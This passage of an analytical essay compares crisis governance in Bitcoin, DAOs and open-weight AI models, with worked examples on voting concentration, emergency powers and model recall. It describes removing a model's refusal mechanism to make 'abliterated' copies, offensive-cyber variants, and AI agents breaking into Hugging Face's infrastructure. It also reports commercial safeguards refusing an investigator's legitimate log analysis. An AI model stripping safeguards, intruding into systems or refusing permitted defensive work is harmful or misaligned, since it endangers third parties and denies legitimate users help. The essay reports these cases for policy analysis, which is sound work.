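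The companies came forward on 5 December in a joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the mathematics and had always been there. They did not affect the American government's new standards for resisting quantum computers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The two companies had reported the flaws to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and again did not name the algorithms. They also announced that they would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

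There are good reasons to keep the methods secret. Publishing them would help thieves before anyone could move their coins to safety, and even naming an algorithm would show other researchers where to look. But secrecy is awkward for Bitcoin's users, who chose a system in which they don't have to trust anyone. To judge whether a freeze is justified, they now need to know how likely the signatures are to fail, and the people with the best information work at two companies and a few government agencies that won't share it.

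Investors couldn't judge the danger either. Bitcoin traded at $44,392 on 5 December, down more than 11% in a day, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027* (2026). The slump had causes besides the warnings, and a Deutsche Bank analyst pointed to American monetary policy, withdrawals from bitcoin funds and competition from AI investments. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official who said "People don't need to hoard food", and describes the joint statement as part of an effort to calm people after a week of mixed messages.

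### What nine developers could promise

On 3 December, nine of Bitcoin's best-known developers posted a statement on the forum Delving Bitcoin (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026, *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*). They made quantum-resistant signatures their top priority and committed to drafting proposals by the end of January 2027 for a signature scheme, the changes to Bitcoin's payment language that it needs, and at least one new type of address. The nine wrote that they knew of no concrete attacks and had no private information. They signed as individuals and added that adoption would depend on Bitcoin's users "like any other proposal".

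They did not mention a freeze. This was probably wise, because hardly anyone objects to a new, optional type of address, and a freeze makes no sense until owners have somewhere safe to move their coins.

Who signed matters, even though the nine signers claimed no authority. *Bitcoin developers are mostly not concerned about quantum risk*, an earlier critical piece, tried to rank the informal gatekeepers of Bitcoin's code and complained that they deliberately kept their power hard to see. It put Pieter Wuille first "by far" and also listed Jonas Nick, and both are among the nine. Their signatures show wallet makers and exchanges that a proposal is coming and that the people most able to delay it support it, which makes it safer to start preparing.

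But the task is much larger than in 2013, when two mining pools could shift the whole network. This time miners and nodes have to adopt the new rules, wallets and exchanges have to support them, and then each owner has to move her own coins. If moving the coins takes 50 million payments, at five payments a second it would take almost four months, even if nobody used Bitcoin for anything else.

The new signatures would make this worse because they are big. With ML-DSA, one of the American government's new standards, a signature and public key together take at least 3,732 bytes, compared with about 96 for Bitcoin's most compact kind today. Blocks would hold far fewer payments unless users raised the size limit, the question that divided them from 2015 to 2017. ML-DSA is also based on lattices, and according to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic wrote that its November result should "lower our long-term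 confidence" in that family of methods. Signatures based only on hash functions would avoid this doubt, and several developers are working on them. The NSA's hurry surprised Schneier partly because all the new methods are relatively young. If Bitcoin's users picked the wrong one, they would have to go through the whole migration again, whereas a company could replace it with an update.

Strategy, BlackRock and other large investors pledged 15 million dollars over three years for research into Bitcoin's security, according to The Block's *Strategy, BlackRock form Bitcoin Security Consortium to prepare for quantum computing threat*. Each firm decides where its own share goes. The firms can fund better draft proposals, but they can't make anyone install the resulting software.

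Hamilton thinks the software could be ready "maybe even before June", but distinguishes releasing it from activating it, and nobody has given a date for activation. One forum member replied to the nine that changes to Bitcoin's rules usually take years. The same member assumed the danger came from quantum computers, but Valsorda thinks it probably doesn't, so even people following the news closely disagreed about how much time they had.

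### Practising on something easy

A month before the warnings, Matt Corallo, another of the nine, gave an 80% chance that the network would adopt a more routine change, BIP-54, as its next soft fork, according to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin BIP-54 Consensus Cleanup Soft Fork Plan* (2026). BIP-54, which developers call the Great Consensus Cleanup, would fix four old bugs in Bitcoin's rules. One of them, the "time warp", lets miners who control most of the computing power falsify the times on their blocks and so lower the difficulty of mining. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Devs Explore TCP Hole Punching, BIP-54 Timeline* (2026) reports that developers were discussing activation in 2027 but had no formal timetable.

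The bugs are worth fixing, and fixing them would also be practice for later upgrades. Bitcoin's last soft fork was Taproot, in 2021, and users have been deadlocked over what to do next ever since. Many people who now run mining pools, exchanges and wallets have never been through an upgrade. A small, uncontroversial one would let them settle how miners signal, what majority is enough and how long everyone gets to prepare. If something went wrong, they would find out while little was at stake.

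Users' best evidence that others will switch is that they switched last time, so each successful upgrade also gives users more reason to expect the next one to succeed. After five years without an upgrade, a user might reasonably doubt that others will switch, and stay put for that reason alone. In this way, a community could lose the ability to coordinate even if its members were as willing to change as before.

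It is hard to tell whether this has happened to Bitcoin. Five years without a soft fork might mean that users can't agree, or only that they haven't needed to. Practice also has limits. The planned hard fork of August 2013 went smoothly, but it didn't help anyone settle the block size dispute two years later, because by then people wanted different things. A rehearsal with BIP-54 could teach people how to activate new signatures, which most of them will want, but it could not help them agree on whether to freeze Nakamoto's coins.

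Luke Dashjr and others did attempt one contested change in 2026. They backed BIP 110, a temporary soft fork to limit the data that people can put in Bitcoin payments. Like BIP 148 in 2017, it set miners a deadline for signalling support, but when that day came, on 8 August 2026, almost all of them carried on as before. In *Draft BIP*, Dashjr calls their blocks invalid and accuses the miners of attempting "a hostile hard fork". His side has since made its own hard fork, with a mining puzzle that the existing miners' machines can't solve.

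This apparent failure to coordinate is poor evidence that Bitcoin's users have lost the ability to do so. Miners could defeat BIP 110 by continuing to do what they were already doing. Adopting new signatures will require nearly everyone to do something different, which they last managed in 2021.

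## What studies across many systems find about voting, power and acceptance

Crises become famous because they were unusual, so the cases described so far are a biased sample. Researchers have also compared many systems at once, including ones where nothing dramatic happened. Most of this work concerns DAOs. The name now covers any organisation, such as Arbitrum's DAO, whose token holders vote on a piece of blockchain software and the money it controls. The studies are less informative about Bitcoin, which has no binding votes to count.

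### Who votes

Few token holders vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research, including a study of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues that found average participation of about 6.3%. In ordinary companies it is 70% to 80%. The 5.5% turnout in Ethereum's vote on the DAO theft was close to the average in that study, so the 12 hours' notice may not have been the main reason turnout was low.

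Some holders have no practical way to vote. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using blockchain data from 1 September 2025. In 36 of them, holders must register their tokens before voting, and on average they had registered only 21% of eligible tokens. Many of the unregistered tokens were on exchanges or in lending services, which usually offer customers no way to register. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these services held more tokens than holders had registered.

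An exchange could vote with those tokens itself, as three exchanges did on Steem. In 2022 Binance registered to vote in the DAO that runs Uniswap, a trading service, but withdrew after an outcry and called the registration a mistake. Lido, another of the 48, requires no registration to vote. Binance is the largest holder of Lido tokens and, according to Pahari and colleagues, has enough to decide any vote there.

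*Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports much higher turnout, averaging 64%, among DAOs on the Internet Computer, a separate blockchain. This isn't directly comparable with the 6.3%, because it is a share of voting power, and holders there have voting power only if they lock up their tokens. They can also set their votes to follow another voter's automatically.

Most of these DAOs approved more than 90% of their proposals, which *Democracy for DAOs* suggests could reflect either trust or centralisation. Another likely reason is that hopeless proposals never reach a vote. *Report on Blockchain Governance Dynamics* (De Filippi, Cossar and colleagues, 2024) describes how networks first use non-binding polls to filter out unpopular ideas. On the Cosmos Hub, a proposal also needs a deposit of 250 coins, which the proposer loses if a third of the votes are vetoes. A high approval rate is therefore a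 poor measure of how much people disagree.

### How few people could decide

A common measure of concentration is the Nakamoto coefficient, which the investor Balaji Srinivasan introduced. It is the smallest number of parties who could together control a system, usually by holding more than half of the votes or computing power.

Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens. Five large holders own 20, 12, 10, 8 and 6 of them, and 44 small holders own one each. The four largest holders have exactly 50 tokens between them, just short of a majority, so a majority takes five holders and the coefficient is 5. Now suppose the largest holder is an exchange that doesn't vote, and the small holders don't vote either. The other four cast 36 votes, and the two largest of them have 22, so the coefficient among those who vote is only 2. If the same person owns both of those accounts, it is 1, but nobody can see this from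 the ledger.

In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Cong and colleagues looked at votes cast and found that voters who each had more than 5% of the total on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Kitzler and colleagues studied 872 DAOs and found that in 7.54% of them, insiders (developers, administrators and other contributors) could on average decide votes by themselves.

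In a few DAOs, a single intermediary has a majority of the votes. Curve, a trading service, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to holders who lock up their tokens for four years. Many people want the profits but don't want to wait, so they hand their tokens to a company or program that locks them up instead. This intermediary keeps the votes and gives them a substitute token, which they can sell at any time and which still earns most of the profits. One such intermediary, Convex, has 53% of the votes in Curve, and other intermediaries have 57% in Angle and 65% in Balancer.

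Locking tokens, which was meant to prevent capture, stops an attacker from buying tokens, winning a vote and selling them the next day. None of the DAOs in the study that require locking has suffered such an attack. But locking also made voting so inconvenient that most of Curve's voting power ended up with one intermediary.

### Experts or capture?

A few voters may hold most of the power because others trust them. Most people who own a lending service's token can't judge a change to its code, so they sensibly delegate their votes to someone who can. They can usually take the votes back at any time. Companies, too, get part of their high turnout from investment funds that vote on savers' behalf. But a DAO is in danger if nobody pays attention. Indexed Finance nearly lost its treasury to a malicious proposal before one prominent member noticed and persuaded others at the last minute to vote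 against it.

The Nakamoto coefficient doesn't measure this benefit. If the 44 small holders in the example delegate to one engineer and everyone else votes, turnout rises to 100%. The engineer and the largest holder together have 64 votes, so the coefficient falls from 5 to 2. Power looks more concentrated, although 44 people who hadn't been voting now have a representative.

But delegation accounts for only part of the concentration, most of which comes from who owns the tokens. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, delegation raised the share of the ten largest voters by more than five percentage points, and in one, Gitcoin, by 19.5. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it made almost no difference. Curve's users gave up their votes to Convex to get a better return, not because of its expertise.

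Some cases do look like capture. In 2024 a large holder known as Humpy collected tokens of the lending service Compound in several accounts and passed a proposal to move part of Compound's reserves into a vault under Humpy's control. Counting votes alone doesn't distinguish such a holder from a respected delegate with the same number of votes.

*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) matched voting accounts to the names people use on discussion forums, which yielded 15,259 posts by 391 accounts on 3,981 proposals. Researchers could use such records to check whether the largest delegates discuss the proposals they vote on, and whether they want the same things as the people they represent. These checks wouldn't be enough to rule out capture, because someone who has captured a DAO may also be well informed and write good posts.

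It is therefore more informative to look at who profits. Cong and colleagues found that people who managed proposals traded the tokens and beat the market by 9.5%, while other voters made no significant short-term gain. This suggests that some insiders used what they knew for their own gain, though their proposals may still have been good for the DAO. The most useful evidence would show how voters respond when a delegate votes for something that benefits the delegate at their expense. Delegation is working as its defenders say if voters then delegate their tokens to someone else, but if they stay because they never noticed, the delegate has power without being accountable for it.

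### Written procedures and what people do

For their 2024 report from BlockchainGov, a European research project, De Filippi, Cossar and colleagues read the documents of 11 networks, including Bitcoin, Ethereum and Tezos, and interviewed people involved in them. All the communities they interviewed had been writing down more of their procedures, but the researchers still found a large gap between the documents and what people did. Founders and experienced developers often had influence that wasn't set out in any document. The foundations that support most of these networks usually had no open procedure for choosing their boards.

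Some written rules also leave the decision to someone's judgement. Editors for Zcash, a currency designed for privacy, can reject proposals that contradict the "common expectations" of a significant part of the community, but the rules don't clearly define these expectations. Two organisations control the Zcash trademark, and both must approve an upgraded chain before it can use the name. They have promised not to go against the community's "clear consensus", so in a dispute they would first have to decide whether there was one.

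The gap is often widest in emergencies. In 2021 two friendly hackers told the developers of Polygon, a network linked to Ethereum, about a flaw that put 9.27 billion of its 10 billion coins at risk. The developers asked everyone to install an urgent upgrade but waited several weeks to explain what it fixed, because that would have shown thieves what to attack. About 80% of the network upgraded within 24 hours. Those users trusted the developers without being able to judge the change themselves.

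Polygon later wrote down a procedure for changing its core contracts. Seven members of a 13-member council can approve an ordinary change, which takes effect after ten days so that people who object have time to leave. In an emergency, ten members can make a change immediately.

De Filippi and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to oppose an intervention if no public procedure exists for it. This is plausible, but their own cases don't support it well. Hardly anyone objected to Polygon's secret upgrade or to Bitcoin's improvised rescue in 2013, while many people objected to what Arbitrum's council did in 2026 under published powers. What an intervention does may matter more than whether a public procedure exists for it. The Polygon and Bitcoin interventions repaired software, whereas Arbitrum's council, like Ethereum's users in 2016, moved coins out of somebody's account.

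Even a network with detailed rules may have none for a crisis. Cardano has a constitution and a committee that votes on whether proposals respect it. But *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) says Cardano still leaves emergencies to informal coordination. The paper leaves open when Cardano should give power to an emergency committee, how to limit and revoke that power, and how ordinary voters should review the emergency committee's actions afterward.

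### Emergency powers in 52 cases

Elem and Talmon have the best data on what happens when somebody intervenes. They identified 601 thefts and similar incidents between 2016 and 2026 in which an emergency power could have helped, and somebody used such a power in 130 of them. They then checked the details of 52 interventions.

| Who decided | Cases | Time to contain the incident | Average success in containing the loss |
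|---|---|---|---|
| A few key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% |
| A council or committee | 9 | About 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or the wider community | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The last row does not show that votes work best, because it covers only five cases, and Elem and Talmon point out that in some of them a faster group had already frozen the money. After a theft from Balancer in November 2025, for example, Gnosis Chain, a smaller network, froze stolen assets with a soft fork. A month later its community approved a hard fork that recovered 9.4 million dollars, which was possible only because the freeze had kept the money in place. The case also shows that a community can still agree on a hard fork to take back stolen money, although Ethereum's has refused to do so since 2016.

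Speed has a price. Elem and Talmon add up the expected cost of an emergency power as follows:

standing cost + chance of an attack × (minutes to contain it × damage per minute + disruption to other users)

The standing cost is the trust a network loses because someone has the power to intervene, even if they never use it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an attack each year, and an attacker steals $100,000 a minute until stopped. If key holders take 30 minutes to respond, the thief gets $3 million, an expected loss of $1.5 million a year. If a council takes 75 minutes, the thief gets $7.5 million, an expected loss of $3.75 million a year. If both cause the same disruption, the council is the better choice only if users would pay more than the difference, $2.25 million a year, to avoid depending on the key holders. Nobody knows how to measure how much users would pay, and Elem and Talmon say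 the formula is mainly an aid to clear thinking.

Elem and Talmon tried to measure acceptance by running 271 posts about interventions through a program that scores the tone of words from −1 to +1. The average was +0.028. They take this as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions, but a score so close to zero is very weak evidence, and the people who post about a theft aren't a random sample of users. The differences between topics are more interesting. General posts on Twitter about recovering money averaged +0.236, while posts about emergency pauses averaged −0.128, so people seem to like getting stolen money back more than they like the powers that make it possible.

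One project dealt with this by giving up its power afterwards. StakeWise, which also lost tokens in the Balancer theft, recovered $20.7 million by letting a group of seven destroy the tokens in the thief's account and issue replacements. Its team then started a vote to renounce the power. Giving up the power keeps it from becoming permanent, which is the usual fear about emergency powers, but leaves StakeWise with fewer options if there is another theft.

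### Legitimacy borrowed from the state

Curry used three cases to test whether blockchains make decisions more legitimate, and each case undermined a claim made about blockchains. DAOs are supposed to make decisions by consensus, but a few large token holders dominate them. Ethereum's record was supposed to be unchangeable, but its community changed it. China's state-backed Blockchain-based Service Network spreads records over many computers, but the government can identify users and censor what they do.

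Curry's view is that blockchains borrow their legitimacy, mainly from the state. The best evidence for this is that two parties using systems designed to work without courts appealed to the law when a community turned against them. The person who claimed to be the DAO attacker cited a law firm's opinion that the withdrawals were legal in the United States, and Steemit said the freeze of its coins might be "illegal and criminal".

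But Curry chose cases in which blockchain governance had failed, so the comparison can't show how often it fails. Nobody needed the state's approval to repair Bitcoin in 2010 or 2013. The Ethereum fork is also a debatable example of failure. It broke a promise, but most users went along with it, which made it legitimate by Buterin's definition.

### Would Ostrom's conditions help?

People have managed shared resources without a ruler for much longer than blockchains have existed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, some of which their users had run successfully for centuries. She identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

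- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
- The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- Large systems have several layers of organisation.

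Enthusiasts often describe blockchains as commons of this kind. The comparison works well for monitoring. A farmer on a canal has to watch whether her neighbour takes too much water, whereas every node checks every payment automatically. But nodes can't detect private deals or whether ten accounts belong to one person.

That makes it hard to know who the members are. Of the 48 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' study, only two verify voters' identities. Goldfinch lets anyone buy tokens but asks for identification before they vote, and holders have registered 0.43% of its tokens. Nexus Mutual requires identification even to own tokens, and 72% of its tokens are registered. A DAO can have known members and many registered votes, but only by excluding people who want to stay anonymous. Formally, DAOs mostly meet the condition that people can help change the rules, since anyone with tokens can vote,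 but they meet it much less in practice.

Some networks have graduated penalties for the people who run them. An Ethereum validator loses a little for being offline and much more for signing contradictory blocks. But networks usually have no penalty for people who misuse their votes that falls between a complaint and a drastic step such as freezing their coins. On Steem, one block producer tried a milder penalty, but the others chose a full freeze.

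A cheap way to settle disputes is the condition most clearly missing. Farmers in Valencia, one of Ostrom's examples, have long taken quarrels over water to their own tribunal, which meets every Thursday and decides on the spot. Ethereum's users had no such body in 2016. The dispute over Arbitrum's frozen ether went to a court in New York, and AFRINIC spent years in the courts even though it has a list of known members.

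Ostrom's conditions may be less necessary where people can leave with a copy of the system. Villagers can't duplicate a meadow, so they have a strong reason to set up fines and tribunals that let them keep sharing it. Blockchain users who lose an argument can start another chain, as the founders of Bitcoin Cash and Hive did. But a copy is of little use to Arbitrum's users or AFRINIC's members, so those systems most need a cheap and trusted way to settle disputes.

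## Open-weight AI models: who can act when copies cannot be recalled

A copied AI model works as well for one person as for a million, whereas a copied blockchain is worth little until other people use it too. Developers who publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, give up most of their power over the model, and nobody else gains that power. A few companies can still make the model harder to find or run.

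### From the developer to a private machine

To release an open-weight model, the developer uploads its files to a hub, usually the website of the American company Hugging Face, with a licence that sets out what people may do with them. Some people retrain the model on their own data. Others compress it by storing each number less precisely, which lowers its quality somewhat but lets it run on cheaper machines. Many upload the result as a new model. Hosting companies run popular models on their own servers and charge for each use. The remaining copies run in offices, universities and homes, where no outsider can see how they are used.

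Hugging Face had more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's own figures. More than 170,000 of them derive from Alibaba's Qwen family of models. Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, hold most of the top places on the site's popularity list. Among recent Western models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million.

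China's share of model downloads depends on how downloads are counted. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41% over the previous year. A Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder found 17.1% for the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which studied Hugging Face's whole download history, also gives China 17.1%, after removing duplicate downloads that the public counts include. All three put China ahead of the United States, but downloads don't measure how many people use the models, since one automated system can download the same file every day.

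Individuals publish open-weight models, as do large companies. By Hugging Face's figures, models from independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025. A government that objects to a model can write to a large company such as Alibaba, but it would struggle to find the thousands of people who have published altered versions.

Open-weight models are close to the best closed models in some fields. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, estimates that they trail by about four months on average, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives a range of two to five months. On one software engineering test, GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Z.ai, solved 69% of tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top-scoring model. The gap is much wider in science, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% on one test and OpenAI's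 GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

### Nobody has to agree on a version

In the coordination game, a blockchain user's choice depended on what she expected the others to do. Someone choosing between versions of an AI model hardly needs to consider what others will do. If an altered copy is worth 12 to her and the developer's version is worth 10, she picks the altered copy even if she expects nobody else to run it. A popular model has more tools and advice available, but her copy still works without them.

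An override of an open-weight model can't work as it did on Ethereum in 2016, when people who rejected the fork were left with a coin worth much less. Someone who refuses to delete a model still has what they had before. If a developer finds that a model gives dangerous help and publishes a corrected version, the people who want that help have the least reason to switch. Stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen tokens at any address, but a developer can't disable a downloaded model, which runs without needing anyone's approval.

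Altered copies without safeguards show how easy this kind of exit is. Developers train models to refuse some requests. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small internal part of a model could determine whether it refused, and that removing this part made it much more likely to answer. People call the resulting models "abliterated". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for doing this, calls the safeguards censorship and says that removing them simply turns a model into "an answering machine".

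### A thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 people have a copy of a model and its developer asks all of them to delete it. Each of them does so with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that every copy disappears is

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 (1,000 times) = 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

If a model has 1,000 holders and each has a 99% chance of deleting their copy, ten copies survive on average. For an even chance that none survive, each holder's chance of complying would have to be about 99.93%. Popular models have far more than 1,000 holders. If only one in a hundred of Muse-Glimmer's 1.25 million downloads became a separate, lasting copy, there would be 12,500 holders, and 99% compliance would leave about 125 copies. Any one of the remaining holders could upload the model again.

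The result depends heavily on the assumption that holders decide independently. If one hosting company had all 1,000 copies on its servers and a 99% probability of deleting them all, the chance of eliminating every copy would also be 99%. A complete recall is therefore realistic only while every copy depends on the same few decisions, which is no longer the case once people have the files on their own machines. Holders may also influence each other to keep their copies, because people who had never heard of the model learn from a public recall that it might be worth keeping.

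But eliminating every copy is a strict test of success. If 990 people delete the model and the other ten keep quiet about theirs, someone who looks for it may find nothing. That could help a good deal, especially if the people most likely to misuse the model are not very skilled or persistent.

### What removals left behind

An early test came in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, put a model called GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. He had trained an existing open model on years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racist abuse, and had let bots use it to post there. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, saying that people could use the model for harassment and hate speech. No court or government ordered this. Hugging Face could stop downloads only from its own site, and the files remained available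 from the Internet Archive.

In 2025 the pressure came from a card payment company. It objected to some of the material on Civitai, a hub for models that generate images, many of them pornographic. It cut Civitai off in May, even though the site had already tightened its rules. The same month, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, which users had often used to make fake sexual images. The news site 404 Media reported in July that users had since uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, often under names that hid who they imitated.

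Few people would miss those models, which depicted women without their consent. But the payment company had no duty to weigh the interests of Civitai's users or of the people depicted, and nobody could appeal to it. Its influence also did not extend beyond Civitai, so the models' makers could move them to another website that did not depend on the same company.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a more dangerous model, a version of GLM-5.3 whose title described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The company's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access, disrupt systems or generate malicious code. But in November, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same uploader still on the site, available to anyone who accepted some conditions. The uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another user advertised their version as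 "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one and not the others.

A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the same file can be used to test a company's defences or to attack them. If moderators rely mainly on a model's title, an uploader can get round the rule by changing it. Unlike Arbitrum's council, which had no published criteria for its freezes, Hugging Face has published some criteria for removing models, but an outsider still can't predict what it will remove.

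Removing a model can still help even when copies survive. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but considers that different from offering the finished product to everybody. This seems right, so a removal should be judged by how many people it stops or delays, which nobody has measured.

Some people are preparing for larger removals. Pirate Face lists models for download through BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from each other instead of from one server. Users can check the file against a digital fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered it, so they don't have to trust whoever is sharing it. A file disappears from BitTorrent when the last person sharing it stops, so the site's promise of links "that can never be taken down" is too strong. Obscure models may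 well vanish this way, but volunteers will probably keep sharing a model that somebody is trying to ban.

*LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members' archive that addresses this weakness by giving four times the usual credit for sharing a model that only one other member has. On 30 November the archive held 33 items, 23 of them abliterated. All of the original repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day, so the archive so far protects against removals that mostly haven't happened.

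### What Washington can reach

American officials have looked for ways to limit Chinese models since at least 2025, when the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Americans would then have needed a government licence to access the laboratories' technology. Officials worried about competition and security, and critics accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model.

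In July 2026 the administration was weighing milder measures, including procurement rules and security warnings. Companies also lobbied against going further, and two of the largest, Anthropic and Nvidia, opposed blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). By mid-October the government had still not blacklisted any of the developers (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November it was considering making American companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing.

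All these measures work on companies, which have offices, auditors and business they could lose. A ban would probably have made American cloud providers stop offering the models, and might have made Hugging Face take them down. That could be enough to keep American businesses from depending on Chinese technology, but it would do much less to stop criminals, who can keep the copies they have or download new ones from abroad.

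Anthropic has tried to act before distilled models become public. Zhou reports that in October it changed its service to make distillation harder, partly by stopping users from editing the record of a conversation. Whether or not this works, it applies while Anthropic still controls access. Once a distilled model is public, Anthropic has no more control over it than anyone else does.

### How Hugging Face responded to a break-in

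On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had been involved. Fortune (2026) describes the 23-page report that Hugging Face then published with OpenAI's help.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alarms. The company also brought in outside investigators and reported the incident to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. It had found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models.

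That last finding matters because attackers can also use a hub as a chokepoint. If an intruder had altered a popular model, everyone who downloaded it afterwards could have received the altered version. Only people who already had a copy or a fingerprint of the original could have noticed the change.

The investigation also gave supporters of open models one of their best examples. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's material from an attacker's. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on those machines. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before they need it, and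 four days later *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explained how to do so.

One user commented that the disclosure was unhelpful, and another asked for a way to be notified of future incidents. A third asked whether an organisation without expensive hardware could defend itself with a much smaller model. Someone replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small Nvidia machines.

Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, notes the irony that American models carried out the break-in and a Chinese one helped investigate it. The models OpenAI sells are closed, so keeping weights private did not prevent this attack. The incident makes only a limited case for openness, though, because commercial providers could approve investigators in advance and relax the safeguards for them. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. But a small organisation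 might not get approval in time, and it needs nobody's permission to use a model on its own machines.

### Who controls the hub

*Governing the Ungovernable* (Lozano Paredes, 2025) describes Hugging Face's governance as a mix of company policy and community participation, in which users moderate content and forum discussions shape the rules. But the company makes the final decision about removals, and its owners can sell it. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

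TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) had already reported concerns about the hub's neutrality. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered them in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), promising that the hub would stay open to every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on it.

The Steem case suggests some caution about Nvidia's promises. Steemit's promise not to vote with its coins lasted only until Justin Sun bought the company, and Nvidia's promises also depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. The danger is smaller in one way, because Nvidia has no control over models that people have already downloaded, whereas Sun's coins gave him power over every account on Steem.

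People hardly need to agree on which model to use, but they do need to agree on where to look for one. Huang counts more than 18 million Hugging Face users. A rival can copy the files in a few weeks, but developers will upload to it only if they expect users to come, and users will come only if they expect to find the models there. This coordination game is why the decisions of Hugging Face's owner matter.

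A captured hub might also remove too little. Nvidia earns more when more people run models, and Huang had recently co-written an open letter in favour of open weights, so the company might be slow to take down a harmful model that was popular. It could also make models that run well on rivals' chips harder to find. US officials who wanted Chinese models removed could put pressure on Nvidia, which needs Washington's permission to export some of its chips. There is no evidence that any of this has happened.

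The risk of capture counts against giving a hub broad emergency powers without safeguards. A hub that could remove any model at once, for undisclosed reasons, would be more useful in a crisis, but others would also have more reason to try to control it. Publishing the reason for each removal and letting uploaders appeal would reduce this risk without slowing removals much, since both can happen afterwards.

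### Publishing at once or in stages

*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) sets out where a group of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed about open models. They concluded that open and closed models would both continue to exist, and that the practical question was where to draw the line between them. For the riskiest models they recommended "precautionary friction", such as staged release, in which a developer first limits a model to a small group and gradually opens it to more people.

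The case for staging rests on the recall problem. A developer who waits can still publish later, but one who has published can't take it back. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it brings a benefit of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 100 if it isn't. Publishing immediately is then worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Suppose instead that the developer spends three months testing it, which reduces the benefit from 10 to 9. If the tests catch half of all dangerous models, waiting is worth

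0.95 × 9 − 0.025 × 100 = 6.05.

Waiting is better in this example if the tests catch at least about a fifth of dangerous models, and worse if they catch fewer.

The calculation can't safely assume that nobody else will publish a similar model in the meantime or that the model won't leak. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, but two recent graduates published their own version of the largest about three months before OpenAI did. In 2023 Meta gave access to its LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the files online.

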